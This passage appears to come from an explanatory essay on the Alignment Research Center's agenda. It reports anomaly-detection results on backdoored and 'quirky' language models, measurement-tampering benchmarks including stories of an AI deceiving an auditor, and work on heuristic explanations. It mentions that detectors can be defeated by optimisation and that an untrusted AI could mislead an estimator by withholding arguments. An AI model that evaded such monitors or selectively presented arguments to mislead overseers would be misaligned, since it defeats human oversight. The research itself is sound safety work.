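The result of 0.94 is now mostly of historical interest. EleutherAI pointed out in a later research update that a detector could get a perfect score on the test just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". The group therefore made sets of 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like ones. The 2023 method did significantly worse on this version.

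*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compared many alternative detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some use the activations directly. Others use attribution patching, which estimates how the model's answer would change if an attention head, a component that moves information between words, gave its average output instead. Related detectors estimate how much such changes would reduce a probe's accuracy. Another group uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

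Each detector also needs a rule for turning these measurements into a score. Besides Mahalanobis distance, the researchers used the local outlier factor, which is high for an input that is more isolated than its nearest neighbours in the trusted data. They tested most detectors "online", with only trusted data to learn from. In the "offline" setting, a detector could also use the test inputs, without labels showing which were anomalous. The average AUROCs included:

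| What the detector uses | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Effects of attention heads on the answer | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Effects of attention heads on a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Number of features never active on trusted data | – | 0.74 |
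| A probe for common misconceptions | The probe's output | 0.64 | – |
| Activations, offline | "Quantum entropy", which gives extra weight to directions where the test data vary unusually much | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The offline detectors did better, but they are less useful against a betrayal that does lasting harm. They did better because they could compare many untrusted inputs, so they suit problems that people can correct gradually as examples come in. An operator who needs to stop the first betrayal needs an online detector. The best online detector averaged 0.76 on Llama. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, it would catch about 9 per cent of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

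The averages also hide large differences between tasks. For the online detectors, Johnston and colleagues report:

| Task | Mistral: average detector | Mistral: best detector | Llama: average detector | Llama: best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five tasks) | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
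| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Even the best-detector columns overstate practical performance, because the best detector varies by task and nobody would know in advance which to use. In EleutherAI's update, for example, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations scored at least 0.988 on most tasks but only 0.57 on whether one sentence implies another. Detectors that used attribution patching scored over 0.9 on that task, but combining the two types didn't clearly improve the average. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

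Some of the failures have causes other than the detectors. In the science questions, over 99 per cent of the easy answers were "true" and over 99 per cent of the hard ones "false", so even Alice's test questions looked very different from the trusted data. Llama also failed to learn Bob's behaviour properly on some tasks, which left little to detect. The paper is inconsistent about which tasks these were, but it reports that Llama did learn to treat Bob differently on populations and sentiment, where detection was also poor.

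Even the successful detectors may have responded to the kind of name in the prompt rather than to the faulty rule. On Mistral, the best offline detector scored 0.93 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, so it was not just responding to wrong answers. The online detectors averaged 0.88 on modular addition, even though Mistral barely learned to answer it differently for Bob. A detector that responds to the name would do well here but fail wherever the bad behaviour has no such cue.

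Trying more scoring rules may not help much, because the detectors that use activations mostly give similar results. Across tasks and layers, results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for the sparse autoencoder. Detection mostly worked where Alice's and Bob's activations were far apart. Attribution patching was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal.

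EleutherAI also looked for the mechanism by replacing activations from an Alice prompt with those from an otherwise identical prompt for Bob. On several tasks, a single connection between two late layers seemed to play a large part in the switch. This method can't serve as an anomaly detector because it needs known examples of Bob's behaviour, but the result suggests that the models contain a fairly localised difference between the two mechanisms. The attribution detectors that used only attention heads could not have found this connection because it doesn't involve any.

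### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing how detectors handle a new and legitimate way of succeeding, such as a defence of the diamond that nobody has seen before, which the quirky models don't test. The paper, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduces four datasets in which several measurements indicate whether an outcome occurred. In the trusted examples, the measurements are always right. In the untrusted ones, they can all look good either because the outcome is good (a "real positive") or because something has interfered with them (a "fake positive"). A detector has to separate the two without any labels for the untrusted data, and should not flag a real positive just because it is unfamiliar.

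One dataset simulates the vault in short Python programs. A list called the vault starts with a diamond, and a robber and a protector each run a few lines of code. Three measurements check the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector's code makes the shine and description measurements come out right. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 per cent are fake positives and 40 per cent real positives.

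Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements, then looked for information about the true outcome in its activations. One technique trains a probe on cases where the measurements contradict each other, since these suggest tampering that only partly worked. It then uses the probe to find similar signs in cases where all the measurements look good. Christiano helped create this technique, which uses the same kind of evidence as the later proposal to delete parts of a plan and see whether the cameras still agree. Another technique looks for inputs unlike the trusted positives, in the hope that fake positives will look stranger than real ones.

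The researchers compared these techniques with simple baselines, such as training only on trusted data, and with a probe that had the true answers in training:

| Dataset | What a detector must decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Four techniques beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story will make its profit target or only deceive the auditor | The probe for partial tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
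| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers certain edits, when other conditions can trigger similar ones | The probe for partial tampering beat the baselines but not the probe with true answers |
| Function correctness | Whether a program that passes all its tests is correct | No technique did significantly better than the baselines |

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how close the techniques came to the probe with the true answers on the diamond data. Its results on the stories are clearer, and simple probes fitted to trusted data sometimes did worse than chance there. Some of the untrusted AIs in the stories make real profits by hacking or forgery, so their plans sound like tampering but succeed. A detector that treats everything unfamiliar as suspicious would have trouble with such cases.

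The techniques did worst on two datasets where failed tampering leaves no strong evidence. Roger and colleagues don't know whether they failed because the datasets are unrealistic or for a reason that would also apply to real tampering. The function dataset has a further problem, since even a probe with the true answers did badly.

### Comparing responses to small changes in the weights

In the most recent test, Keenan and colleagues make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects its loss on trusted inputs and on a new one. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both. The detector therefore flags a new input if its losses have a low average correlation with those of the trusted inputs. Nobody has the correct answer for a new input, so its loss measures how strongly the changed model still favours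 the original model's answer.

They tested this on backdoors in image classifiers and in language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. One language model gives a hostile reply when the prompt contains a particular tag. Another gives one when a short biography shows that the user is a software engineer, so the model has to infer the trigger from context. On the second model, the new detector had an AUROC of 0.98, while four detectors that use activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. With the simple tag, the new detector scored 0.99 on Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model in the study.

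It also reached 1.00 on quirky addition, but this is weaker evidence. The test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, the names were the original Alice and Bob, and earlier detectors had already reached 1.00 on addition under harder conditions. Keenan and colleagues did not report results for the tasks where those detectors failed, such as sentiment.

The method is also slow. Checking one input took about 12 seconds on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama with a high-end processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds on Gemma for detectors that use activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm flags from a faster detector. But the more accurate method would then never check anomalies that the faster detector missed.

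One of their experiments is relevant to Matolcsi's worry that a deceptive model may already have misbehaved in the trusted data. Working with an image classifier, they added the backdoor's trigger to 5 per cent of the trusted images. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when it averaged over all trusted images, and from 1.00 to 0.88 when it averaged within each class. The detector tolerated some contamination, at least for a simple trigger on a small model.

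A limited search found no other MAD tests from late 2025 or 2026 on language models, and none from that period on a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Keenan and colleagues list performance on larger models as an open question. Johnston and colleagues got worse results on Llama than on Mistral, which they consider less capable, but two models are too few to show a trend.

### The limits of planted anomalies

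In the quirky and backdoored models, the researchers chose the bad behaviour, gave it a simple trigger and trained the model on many examples of it. This may separate the mechanisms much more cleanly than deception that develops by itself would. Johnston and colleagues warn that real tasks will differ systematically from theirs, and that detection on those tasks could be no better than chance.

Mallen and Belrose also point out that a model might always use a mechanism that doesn't track the truth, as the human simulator does, but give wrong answers only on questions that people can't check. The quirky models instead switch to a separate rule for Bob, and that rule doesn't appear in the trusted data. Detecting the switch is therefore little evidence that a detector would catch a model that uses the same bad mechanism throughout.

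The experiments also don't test ARC's central idea, because none of the detectors uses an explanation of the model's behaviour. They measure how unusual the model's internal activity is on an input, but not how much of the output is explained by the normal reasons. Attribution patching and the method of changing weights come somewhat closer, because they measure what the output depends on. So the detectors' failures aren't evidence against using explanations to detect anomalies, nor do their successes show that anyone can find such an explanation.

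The models in the quirky and tampering experiments also didn't try to avoid detection. Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets and listed robustness to evasion as a question for future work. Optimising against a detector that reads activations can defeat it. Keenan and colleagues' detector scored 1.00 on a model optimised against a different detector, so we can't infer from this result how theirs would do as the target.

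Johnston and colleagues think MAD may already be useful where the stakes are low, for example to discard some bad training examples, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better tests. Even a high average score would not meet ARC's worst-case standard.

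## Explaining a behaviour without proving it

ARC needs a formal definition of explanation, and it chose the heuristic argument, which supports an estimate without proving it and can be overturned by further argument. This is a weaker standard than mathematical proof, which is also a candidate. A short proof often shows why a statement is true, and a computer can check it, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it.

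### What proofs cost on a small network

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested what they could prove about a network simple enough to understand. With funding from ARC, they trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

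The researchers first worked out how the models do this. Each model gives every number in the input a weight, then copies the numbers towards the output in proportion to their weights. A number's weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in the number's size, so the largest number usually dominates.

They then wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving that a model's accuracy is at least some figure b. Each strategy is a calculation that takes the model's weights and returns b, together with a general proof that b can never exceed the true accuracy. The number of arithmetic operations in the calculation serves as the length of the proof. Four of the strategies show the pattern:

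| Strategy | Growth of the cost with the number of possible values, v | Operations | Accuracy proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | v⁵ | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| "Cubic" proof | v³ | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| "Sub-cubic" proof | v² | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | v² | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof uses the fact that the models barely respond to the order of the numbers. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. If a model is right on every such sequence that uses only an input's numbers and keeps its largest number and its last number, it must be right on that input too. This takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every input, and the guarantee drops by less than five percentage points.

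So understanding a model makes proofs about it shorter. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds when the interpretation matched the model more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations of networks, by turning an explanation into a proof and then checking how short the proof is and how much it guarantees.

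The next step, from the cubic to the sub-cubic proof, cut the operations by a factor of 16 but lost much more guaranteed accuracy, another 25 points. The loss arises because a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. When the researchers replaced several of a model's weight matrices with simpler versions, each replacement introduced only a small error. But a proof had to allow for those errors combining in the worst possible way, which made its bound on the total error far larger than the real error and its guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason, or at least none that people could read, why such errors don't build up. Their models had one layer, while a large language model has many more for errors to pass through.

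The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. It attributes this to a familiar problem in mathematics, that a lack of structure is very hard to prove. For example, no one has been able to prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though there is no reason to guess otherwise. Similarly, suppose a researcher finds a neuron that detects curves and passes its signal to a later neuron. To prove that the later neuron responds to curves, the researcher would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. In practice, researchers assume that none does unless they find one.

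ARC wants to justify that assumption. Gabriel Wu, while visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same models that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, the explanation's estimates are much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

### Guessing the number of twin primes

The theory behind this is older than the experiment. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) begins with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. No one has proved whether there are infinitely many, but it is easy to estimate how many there should be below a million.

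A number near x is prime with a probability of about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about 1 in 14. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability 1/(ln x)². Adding up these probabilities for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs. (Christiano and colleagues use the simpler formula N/(ln N)², which gives about 5,240, because it ignores the fact that primes are more common among smaller numbers.)

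The two events are not quite independent, however. Any prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. A random number escapes it two times in three, but if x isn't a multiple of 3, then x + 2 escapes it only half the time. That multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, the factor for 7 is 35/36, and so on:

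2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × … ≈ 1.32

| Method | Twin primes below one million |
|---|---|
| Assume independence | about 6,250 |
| Correct for shared divisibility | about 8,250 |
| Count them | 8,169 |

The first estimate is 24 per cent too low and the second is 1 per cent too high, and neither required finding any pairs.

The first step used the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as uncorrelated until someone points out a reason for correlation. The default guess for the average of a product, E[XY], is therefore E[X]E[Y]. The mathematician Terence Tao had already described the principle in much this form, and Christiano and colleagues wanted to turn it into a formal system. They sampled a list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this sort for more than three quarters of them, though they warn against taking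 that figure too seriously.

Pairs of the form x and x + 1 show the danger. Assuming independence again gives about 6,250 pairs of primes below a million, and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 took account of chance in how the primes fall, but not of the possibility that there was an argument nobody had yet thought of.

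### What to ask of an estimator

A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a formally defined quantity Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess, written Ẽ(Y, π₁, …, πₙ). Its role for heuristic arguments is like that of a proof verifier for proofs. A verifier accepts a proof or gives no verdict, while an estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments, and revises it as arguments come in. It does not look for arguments, so the estimate is only as good as the ones it receives. One sound proof is enough to establish a statement, but two sound heuristic arguments can move the estimate in opposite directions, so the estimator must also be able to combine them.

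An estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns their midpoint can give inconsistent estimates. Suppose nobody can prove anything about two bits A and B. Exactly one of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, and the others equal 0. The estimator gives each product ½, the midpoint of 0 and 1, so its estimates add up to 2 although the true total is always 1.

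Christiano and colleagues therefore ask for six properties:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a constant c is c |
| Linearity | Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y), given the same arguments |
| Respect for proofs | A proof that X ≥ 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments are added |
| Irrelevant arguments | They don't change the estimate |
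| Repetition and order | They don't change it either |
| Presumption of independence | Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X)Ẽ(Y) unless an argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related |

The fourth and sixth properties are still informal, since nobody has precisely defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six. They did not require every new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because they don't think any estimator could do that. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 rightly raises the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the valid proof has moved the estimate further from the truth.

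### From one shared input to a whole network

Logic circuits make a good test because every step is simple. Take the circuit "(a and b) or (a and c)", and let each input be 1 or 0 with equal probability. Each "and" gives 1 a quarter of the time. If the two were independent, at least one of them would give 1 with probability

1 − (3/4)² = 7/16.

But both contain a, so they both give 1 whenever a, b and c are all 1, which happens one time in eight, not one in sixteen as independence implies. The difference, 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16, is their covariance. The chance that at least one gives 1 is lower by this amount, and subtracting it from 7/16 gives the correct answer of 3/8. The argument here is the observation that the two share an input.

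The same idea works on networks that calculate with ordinary numbers. Mean propagation goes through the network one step at a time and estimates the average of each value. It adds the averages for a sum, which is always right, and multiplies them for a product, which is right only if the two factors are uncorrelated.

Covariance propagation also keeps an estimate of how each pair of values varies together. It estimates the average of a product xy as

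E[x]E[y] + Cov(x, y).

The next step requires the covariance of this product with every other value, which depends on how three values vary together. The method doesn't track this, so it also assumes by default that the values follow a joint bell curve.

Suppose z is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A network squares it to get z², squares the result to get z⁴, and multiplies the two to get z⁶. The estimated averages are:

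| Value | Mean propagation | Covariance propagation | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z⁴ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| z⁶ | 0 | 7 | 15 |

Mean propagation goes wrong at the first step because it treats z as independent of itself. Covariance propagation gets two steps further but fails at z⁶ because z² doesn't follow a bell curve, since it can't be negative and is occasionally very large.

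Cumulants measure what covariances miss. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second cumulant of two variables is their covariance. The third cumulant of X, Y and Z is the part of E[XYZ] that remains after subtracting everything their means and covariances account for:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

For three copies of z², this comes to 8, exactly the amount missing from the estimate of z⁶. Cumulant propagation tracks such terms up to whatever order the available computation allows and assumes that the rest are zero. This generalises the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated unless someone points out a relationship, to the assumption that any n quantities have no relationship beyond what smaller groups of them already explain.

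In an ordinary neural network, each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and then applies a simple non-linear function to each result. If the inputs have means m and covariances C, the multiplication gives results with means of exactly Wm and covariances of exactly WCWᵀ. The non-linear function creates new higher cumulants, and the estimator needs a rule for how many to carry into the next layer.

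Covariance propagation on a circuit with n steps has to handle about n² pairs, and higher cumulants involve many more combinations. An argument can be a list of the combinations worth tracking, and the estimator sets the others to zero. Adding a second argument means merging the lists. A good argument includes the few relationships that matter, so the estimate is both quick and accurate.

Cumulant propagation has every property on the list except respect for proofs, which it can violate badly. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance is 0.9 for X and Y and for Y and Z. The argument doesn't include the covariance of X and Z, so the estimator uses 0. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, although the average of a square can't be negative.

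Replacing negative estimates with 0 would discard the information behind them, and a simple version of this fix would violate linearity. A better guess is that X and Z are related only through Y, which makes their covariance 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the estimate 0.42. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably the right answer in this case. But the same problem arises with higher cumulants, and they knew of no general fix for those that avoided an exponential amount of computation. In 2022, finding one was their first priority in formalising the presumption of independence.

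The method can be useful even without the repair. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that cumulant propagation beats sampling on wide networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training creates relationships that no default assumption would predict.

### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

Since the original six properties don't fully specify a good estimator, ARC looked for additional ones. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimate was probably too low, the estimate should already have been higher.

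ARC's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its expected value is 4.5 and the estimate for all twenty is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are proven, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. Before the first proof, there is no reason to expect the estimate to rise rather than fall.

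In general, let Π be a set of arguments and Π′ a smaller set taken from it, and write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given Π. The first of two proposed rules, iterated estimation, is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In other words, if an estimator is given only Π′ and used to estimate its own output given all of Π, the result should equal its current estimate. Ordinary expectations in probability theory obey the same law.

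The second rule, error orthogonality, is that the estimator should estimate that its error on one quantity is uncorrelated with its estimate of another. If its estimates of Y tended to be too low when its estimates of X were high, it could improve its estimates of Y by adding a multiple of its estimates of X.

Both rules are hard to use as tests. An estimator could satisfy the first by treating questions about its own output as a special case, which would show nothing about the quality of its other estimates. And a useful estimator is likely to be a complicated program, so it is difficult to work out what it should estimate about its own output.

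Christiano and colleagues therefore also tried a more objective standard, which requires an estimator's errors to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors over a chosen probability distribution of problems. For one of their two test problems, the average product of several correlated bell-curve variables, they prove that computing an accurate estimator of a linear form is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows how to do that efficiently. They conjecture that computing an accurate estimator of any form is also infeasible for this problem. Approximate accuracy is feasible under some assumptions about the predictors, and they leave the general case open. The natural standards for a good estimator are therefore either hard to check or, in at least one case, require too much computation to meet exactly.

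### Surprise accounting

An estimator turns an explanation into a number, but a correct number doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Listing a model's output on every possible input gives the right average without explaining anything. Surprise accounting is ARC's way to measure how much an explanation explains:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

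Both terms are measured in bits of surprise. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The first term counts the choices in the explanation that had to come out one way for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks given the explanation. The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but they can be added because they share a unit.

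The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit with eight inputs. The inputs feed two halves, each made of seven "and" and "or" gates with "not" gates scattered among them, and a final gate combines the halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
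|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an "or", which gives TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the "not" gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern, so when one half is FALSE the other is more often TRUE | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, every "and" in one half corresponds to an "or" in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

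The pattern of "not" gates involves 15 pairs, so describing it takes 15 bits. The gain barely justifies the extra length, since the estimated chance of TRUE rises only from 75 to about 78 per cent. Seven more bits complete the explanation by showing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so one of the two is always TRUE.

The best explanation in this case is a proof, but in other cases it may not be. For a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input as thoroughly as possible, the best explanation may be that the output looks random because it has no relevant structure. A table of memorised facts can also adequately explain how a model answers questions, as long as no shorter explanation exists. The total gives some idea of when to stop looking, because if it matches the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to expect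 a better explanation. ARC uses the no-coincidence principle to approach the separate question of whether every surprising behaviour has a good explanation. ARC's Jacob Hilton stresses that the "reason" this principle requires may be a heuristic argument.

This could help with behaviour that people can only partly observe. Suppose someone had tested the circuit on a sample of inputs and knew only that it gives TRUE at least 99 per cent of the time. The 23-bit explanation would probably still have the lowest total, and it would show that the circuit never gives FALSE.

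To use the method on a real network, ARC would write down a general form of explanation with adjustable parameters and use gradient descent to find the values that minimise total surprise. It expects to do this while the model is training, partly so that the explanation can account for any backdoor that training introduces. The proposal leaves out many details, including the basic one of how to decide which steps of an explanation count as coincidences. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues had considered using the argument's length, but thought this too crude to be the right formula.

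### How causal scrubbing differs

Researchers already have experimental ways to test explanations of networks. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, an explanation is a claim about which of a model's internal activations can be swapped for others without affecting its behaviour. If an explanation says that a neuron responds only to whether a bracket is open, then replacing its activation on one text with an open bracket with its activation on another such text should not change the model's behaviour. The researchers make all the swaps that the explanation permits, run the model and measure how much of its performance remains. They applied this to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that checks whether brackets match. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, presents the method as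 a way to measure how well an interpretation explains a behaviour.

Compact proofs, causal scrubbing and heuristic estimators all have to do something about the parts of a model that the explanation doesn't cover:

| Method | Treatment of the unexplained parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compact proof | Give them the values that would harm performance most | A guaranteed minimum |
| Causal scrubbing | Give them values taken from other inputs, then run the model | A measurement on sampled inputs |
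| Heuristic estimator | Presume that they are unrelated, and calculate the consequences | An estimate that further arguments can change |

Causal scrubbing is much more practical than the estimator, which exists only for simple cases. But it relies on running the model, so it provides little information about behaviour too rare to appear in the runs. It also needs someone to supply the explanation, which it then tests by its effects, whereas ARC wants the explanation itself to yield the estimate.

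Christiano and colleagues describe this as the difference between inductive and deductive reasoning. Suppose a sum has 2²⁵⁶ terms, and someone checks a thousand at random and finds that they all equal 7. An inductive estimator infers that the rest are probably 7 as well and estimates the sum as 7 × 2²⁵⁶. A deductive estimator changes its estimate only by what those thousand terms contribute, which is next to nothing, until it receives a reason for the others to be 7 too. Induction is clearly better here for estimating the sum. But it gives the same result for a circuit that someone has deliberately scrambled beyond recognition, so it can't explain why the circuit behaves as it does, and ARC needs that explanation for anomaly detection.

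### Missing and misleading arguments

Without proof, an estimate can give a false claim a high probability when a relevant argument is missing. Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2, provides both a success and a failure. For n = 4, the presumption of independence gives a 2.8 per cent chance that a solution exists. Checking small cases and correcting for correlations changes this figure, but it remains small. For n = 3, the same method predicts that solutions almost certainly exist, with about one expected among numbers up to 100, but there are none.

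A search up to a million would have raised suspicion, because the method gave only about a 5 per cent chance of finding no solutions in that range. The real explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution for n = 3 into a larger one. Further analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none. That argument lowers the estimate from 1 to 0. But the heuristic was more accurate than Leonhard Euler's 1769 conjecture that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions. Assuming independence implies infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread, and mathematicians found one in 1988.

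In a neural network, the missing argument could be the one that matters most for safety, such as the link between a backdoor's trigger and a harmful output. Until someone points it out, the presumption of independence treats the two as unrelated, and the estimated risk is too low. A proof couldn't make this mistake, because it would have to rule the link out. ARC proposes searching for structure so thoroughly that nothing important is missed, but an estimator doesn't indicate when the search has gone far enough.

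Valid arguments can also mislead if someone chooses which ones to present. For example, each argument might calculate one term in a sum of 100 terms, half of them +1 and half −1. Someone who reveals only the positive terms can push the estimate from 0 to 50, although the true sum is 0.

Letting an opponent reply doesn't always help. Suppose a third of 300 terms are +2 and the rest are −1, so they again add up to 0. One debater reveals only the +2s and the other only the −1s. After 100 turns each, the estimate is 100, because each +2 moves it twice as far as each −1. In a finite sum the second debater eventually catches up, but Christiano and colleagues construct infinite sums in which the estimate grows without limit while the true value stays finite. They also show that having proven upper and lower limits on the answer doesn't fix the problem.

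Christiano hopes that an untrustworthy AI could help find explanations, since a computer would check whatever it proposed. But checking the proposed arguments doesn't reveal which ones the AI withheld. Surprise accounting offers some protection, because an explanation that makes false predictions about measurable behaviour gets a poor score. This doesn't help with failures too rare to measure, because there are no observations to compare the predictions with.

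Christiano and colleagues think that anyone using an estimate built from untrusted arguments would first have to know how the arguments were chosen and adjust for it. They expect this selection to seriously distort estimates only for badly behaved quantities like those infinite sums. They write that if it also distorted estimates of ordinary quantities, that would call the whole project of formalising heuristic arguments into question.

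## Whether explanations exist and can be found

An estimator can only use the arguments it receives, so ARC's plan relies on two premises. The first is that every surprising regularity in a computation has a reasonably short explanation. The second is that a computer can find the explanation of a network's behaviour using about as much compute as it took to train the network. The first could be true even if the second is false, because a short explanation can still be very hard to find.

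### Gowers's principle

The first premise comes from mathematics. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asks why mathematicians are confident of some unproved claims. One of his examples is that π is normal, which means that every digit, and every string of digits, turns up as often as it would in a random sequence. Nobody has even ruled out that all the digits beyond some point are 0s and 1s. Gowers still thinks π is normal. He argues that any bias in the digits would need a reason, and that almost every reason he can imagine would produce a bias visible in the first million digits. People have calculated more than 62 trillion digits and found no sign of bias.

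His no-coincidence principle generalises this to the claim that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, e^(π√163) equals 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. This is because it is the sum of a series whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640,320³ and 744, and whose other terms are tiny.

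A heuristic argument can explain why a mathematical statement should be true without proving it. The Alignment Research Center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example of Chebyshev's bias, which is that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand heuristically why this should be so, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

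Gowers applies his principle only to sufficiently "natural" statements, roughly those that can be stated without arbitrary constants. ARC needs a version that also covers unnatural statements, because the claim that a particular network predicts text well includes the network's weights, which are billions of arbitrary-looking constants. ARC also needs this version to be precise enough to be true or false.

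### A conjecture about random circuits

ARC formulated such a version in 2023. The preface to *A computational no-coincidence principle* calls ARC's belief in it "at least partly load-bearing" for the whole agenda, though ARC had not worked on it directly for some time.

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which take a string of bits and return a string of the same length. Every gate is one-to-one, so the circuit can run backwards. Let C be such a circuit on 3n bits. The surprising property, P(C), is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

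Suppose n is 20. There are 2⁴⁰ inputs that end in 20 zeros, or about a trillion. If the circuit scrambles its input like a random permutation, each of them has about a one in a million chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so about a million of them should do so. The probability that none does is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n),

which for n = 20 is about 1 in 10^455,000.

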